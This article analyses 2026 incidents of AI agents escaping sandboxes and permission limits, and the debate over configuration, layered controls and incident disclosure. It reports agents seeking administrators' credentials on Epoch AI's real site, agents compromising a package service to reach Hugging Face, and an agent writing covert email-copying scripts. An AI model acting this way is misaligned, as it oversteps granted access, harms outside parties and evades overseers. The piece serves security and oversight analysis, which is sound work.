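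Another disclosure that day concerned an agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran them, so the incident didn't test any permission limits. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training the model to resist prompt injection. Secret copying is closer to what people fear from a scheming model than anything the agents did at Hugging Face, but it is hard to conclude much from a single case with an uncertain cause.

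In October, a research company called Trajectory Labs told agents to obtain the official answers to problems supposedly from a mathematics test owned by the research organisation Epoch AI. The task was deliberately impossible because the problems don't exist, and the company instructed the agents never to give up. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian news report, says that about 40 agents probed Epoch AI's live website on 20 October, looking for administrators' credentials and private records. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents noticed and returned to the real one. After they lost direct access, they tried other routes. Trajectory Labs says that the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this.

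Impossible tasks played a part in the events of May, July and October, which suggests a problem with least privilege itself. Withholding a permission that a task needs makes the task impossible within the rules. Automatic scoping did this to 23% of tasks in Noyan's test. Most agents would presumably fail or ask for help, but a very persistent one may look for a way round the limit. Operators can reduce this risk by giving agents an easy way to report a missing permission and not penalising them for using it. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for completing tasks by unauthorised means.

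### Whether better configuration would have been enough

Engineers disagree about what went wrong. Alderson blames poor configuration and says that every security professional he knows would have rejected OpenAI's sandbox design. He cites another sandbox whose list of allowed addresses was far too broad. He also notes that Anthropic only recently announced that its computing clusters would block outgoing traffic by default, which suggests they hadn't before. He thinks the obvious lesson is to run cyber tests only on machines with no internet access.

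Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, sorts the year's headlines about escaped AI into four kinds of failure. In three of them, he finds the weak point in the kind of infrastructure that school districts' technology offices already manage.

OpenAI's report puts more weight on how much software its agents could reach and how good they were at finding flaws in it. It warns that agents may find a single mistake in an otherwise perfect environment. New mistakes keep appearing, sometimes through several unrelated changes over days or weeks. TechRadar's contributor likewise advises organisations to assume that a capable agent will find every reachable path that helps it, though his employer sells security products.

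The evidence supports Alderson on most of what happened inside OpenAI. No configuration could have removed the unknown flaws in the package service, but a better one could have made them much less useful. If the service had been cut off from the internet and a trusted program had fetched the packages instead, an agent that took over the service could still have tampered with packages, but it couldn't have reached Hugging Face through it. Some of the other weaknesses were familiar. Many agents shared one credential, and on 19 July they exploited an already public Linux flaw.

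Hugging Face's position was harder. It processes files from strangers, so it can't keep hostile users away from the software that does this. It can't assume that software is free of flaws, but it can limit how much a compromised worker can reach. This worked with the narrow credential and failed with the one that led to 54 destinations.

OpenAI concludes that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication "remain as vital as ever", but that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". It now wants several independent controls for each security objective. For instance, high-risk code must run inside a virtual machine, with one set of network limits around the sandbox and another around the whole cluster. This should help if the layers are independent. In July, too much depended on the package service, and once agents had taken it over, separate sandboxes no longer isolated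 them from one another or from the internet.

### What incidents cannot settle

OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for these tests to measure what the models could do. The agents ran without the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its products, and without the usual instructions or automatic review of risky actions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, restoring the instructions and software that surround the models in OpenAI's products could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

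That is a large reduction in how often agents try to exceed their limits, but it does not show how well the limits hold when they do. It may also matter less for a large group. A hundredfold reduction in the 700 attackers would leave seven, and one agent was enough to find the Hugging Face credentials. But seven agents would have had far less help from one another, so the attack might not have got as far as it did.

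The incidents are also limited evidence about a hostile model, because the agents were trying to pass a test and made little effort to hide from people. They left tens of thousands of messages in a shared service and used it so heavily that it crashed, which is how OpenAI discovered the June break-in. A scheming model would have reason to be quieter, and might have kept its administrator access for months. Ordinary deployments are easier to contain in other ways, however, because few operators ask thousands of agents to practise breaking into software for days.

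METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's planned repairs from its investigation. Alderson objects that these are what one would most want an independent body to assess. Nearly everything known about which limits held therefore comes from the companies that ran the systems.

Public reports also rarely mention the attempts that limits stopped. Suppose one sandbox stops 999 of every 1,000 escape attempts, and another stops none. If 1,000 agents each try once to escape the first and one agent tries to escape the second, each sandbox has one incident, and they look equally bad in the public record. OpenAI's report mentions some blocked attempts but doesn't say how many there were. AISI gave the number of runs behind its own incidents, so readers can calculate a rate.

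The available counts of incidents are hard to compare. Manifold Security, a company that sells security for AI, listed 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* The Hindustan Times reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026. At that rate, 59 incidents would take about five days. California sued OpenAI in November and alleged 80 such incidents at that company alone, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These sources evidently define an incident differently, so a rising count may partly reflect a wider definition or more press attention.

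Manifold also found that only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and only 12% gave the exact model and version. For the other 76%, outsiders can't reliably tell whether an agent got past a limit or never encountered one, which is how OpenAI's case and Anthropic's differ. The median delay between an incident and its disclosure was 70 days. If that still holds, half of the incidents that began in late October will not become public before January 2027.

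OpenAI has agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems. Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers and assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect them. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. In ITPro's account of this first phase, none of the four is assigned to test whether the permission limits would hold.
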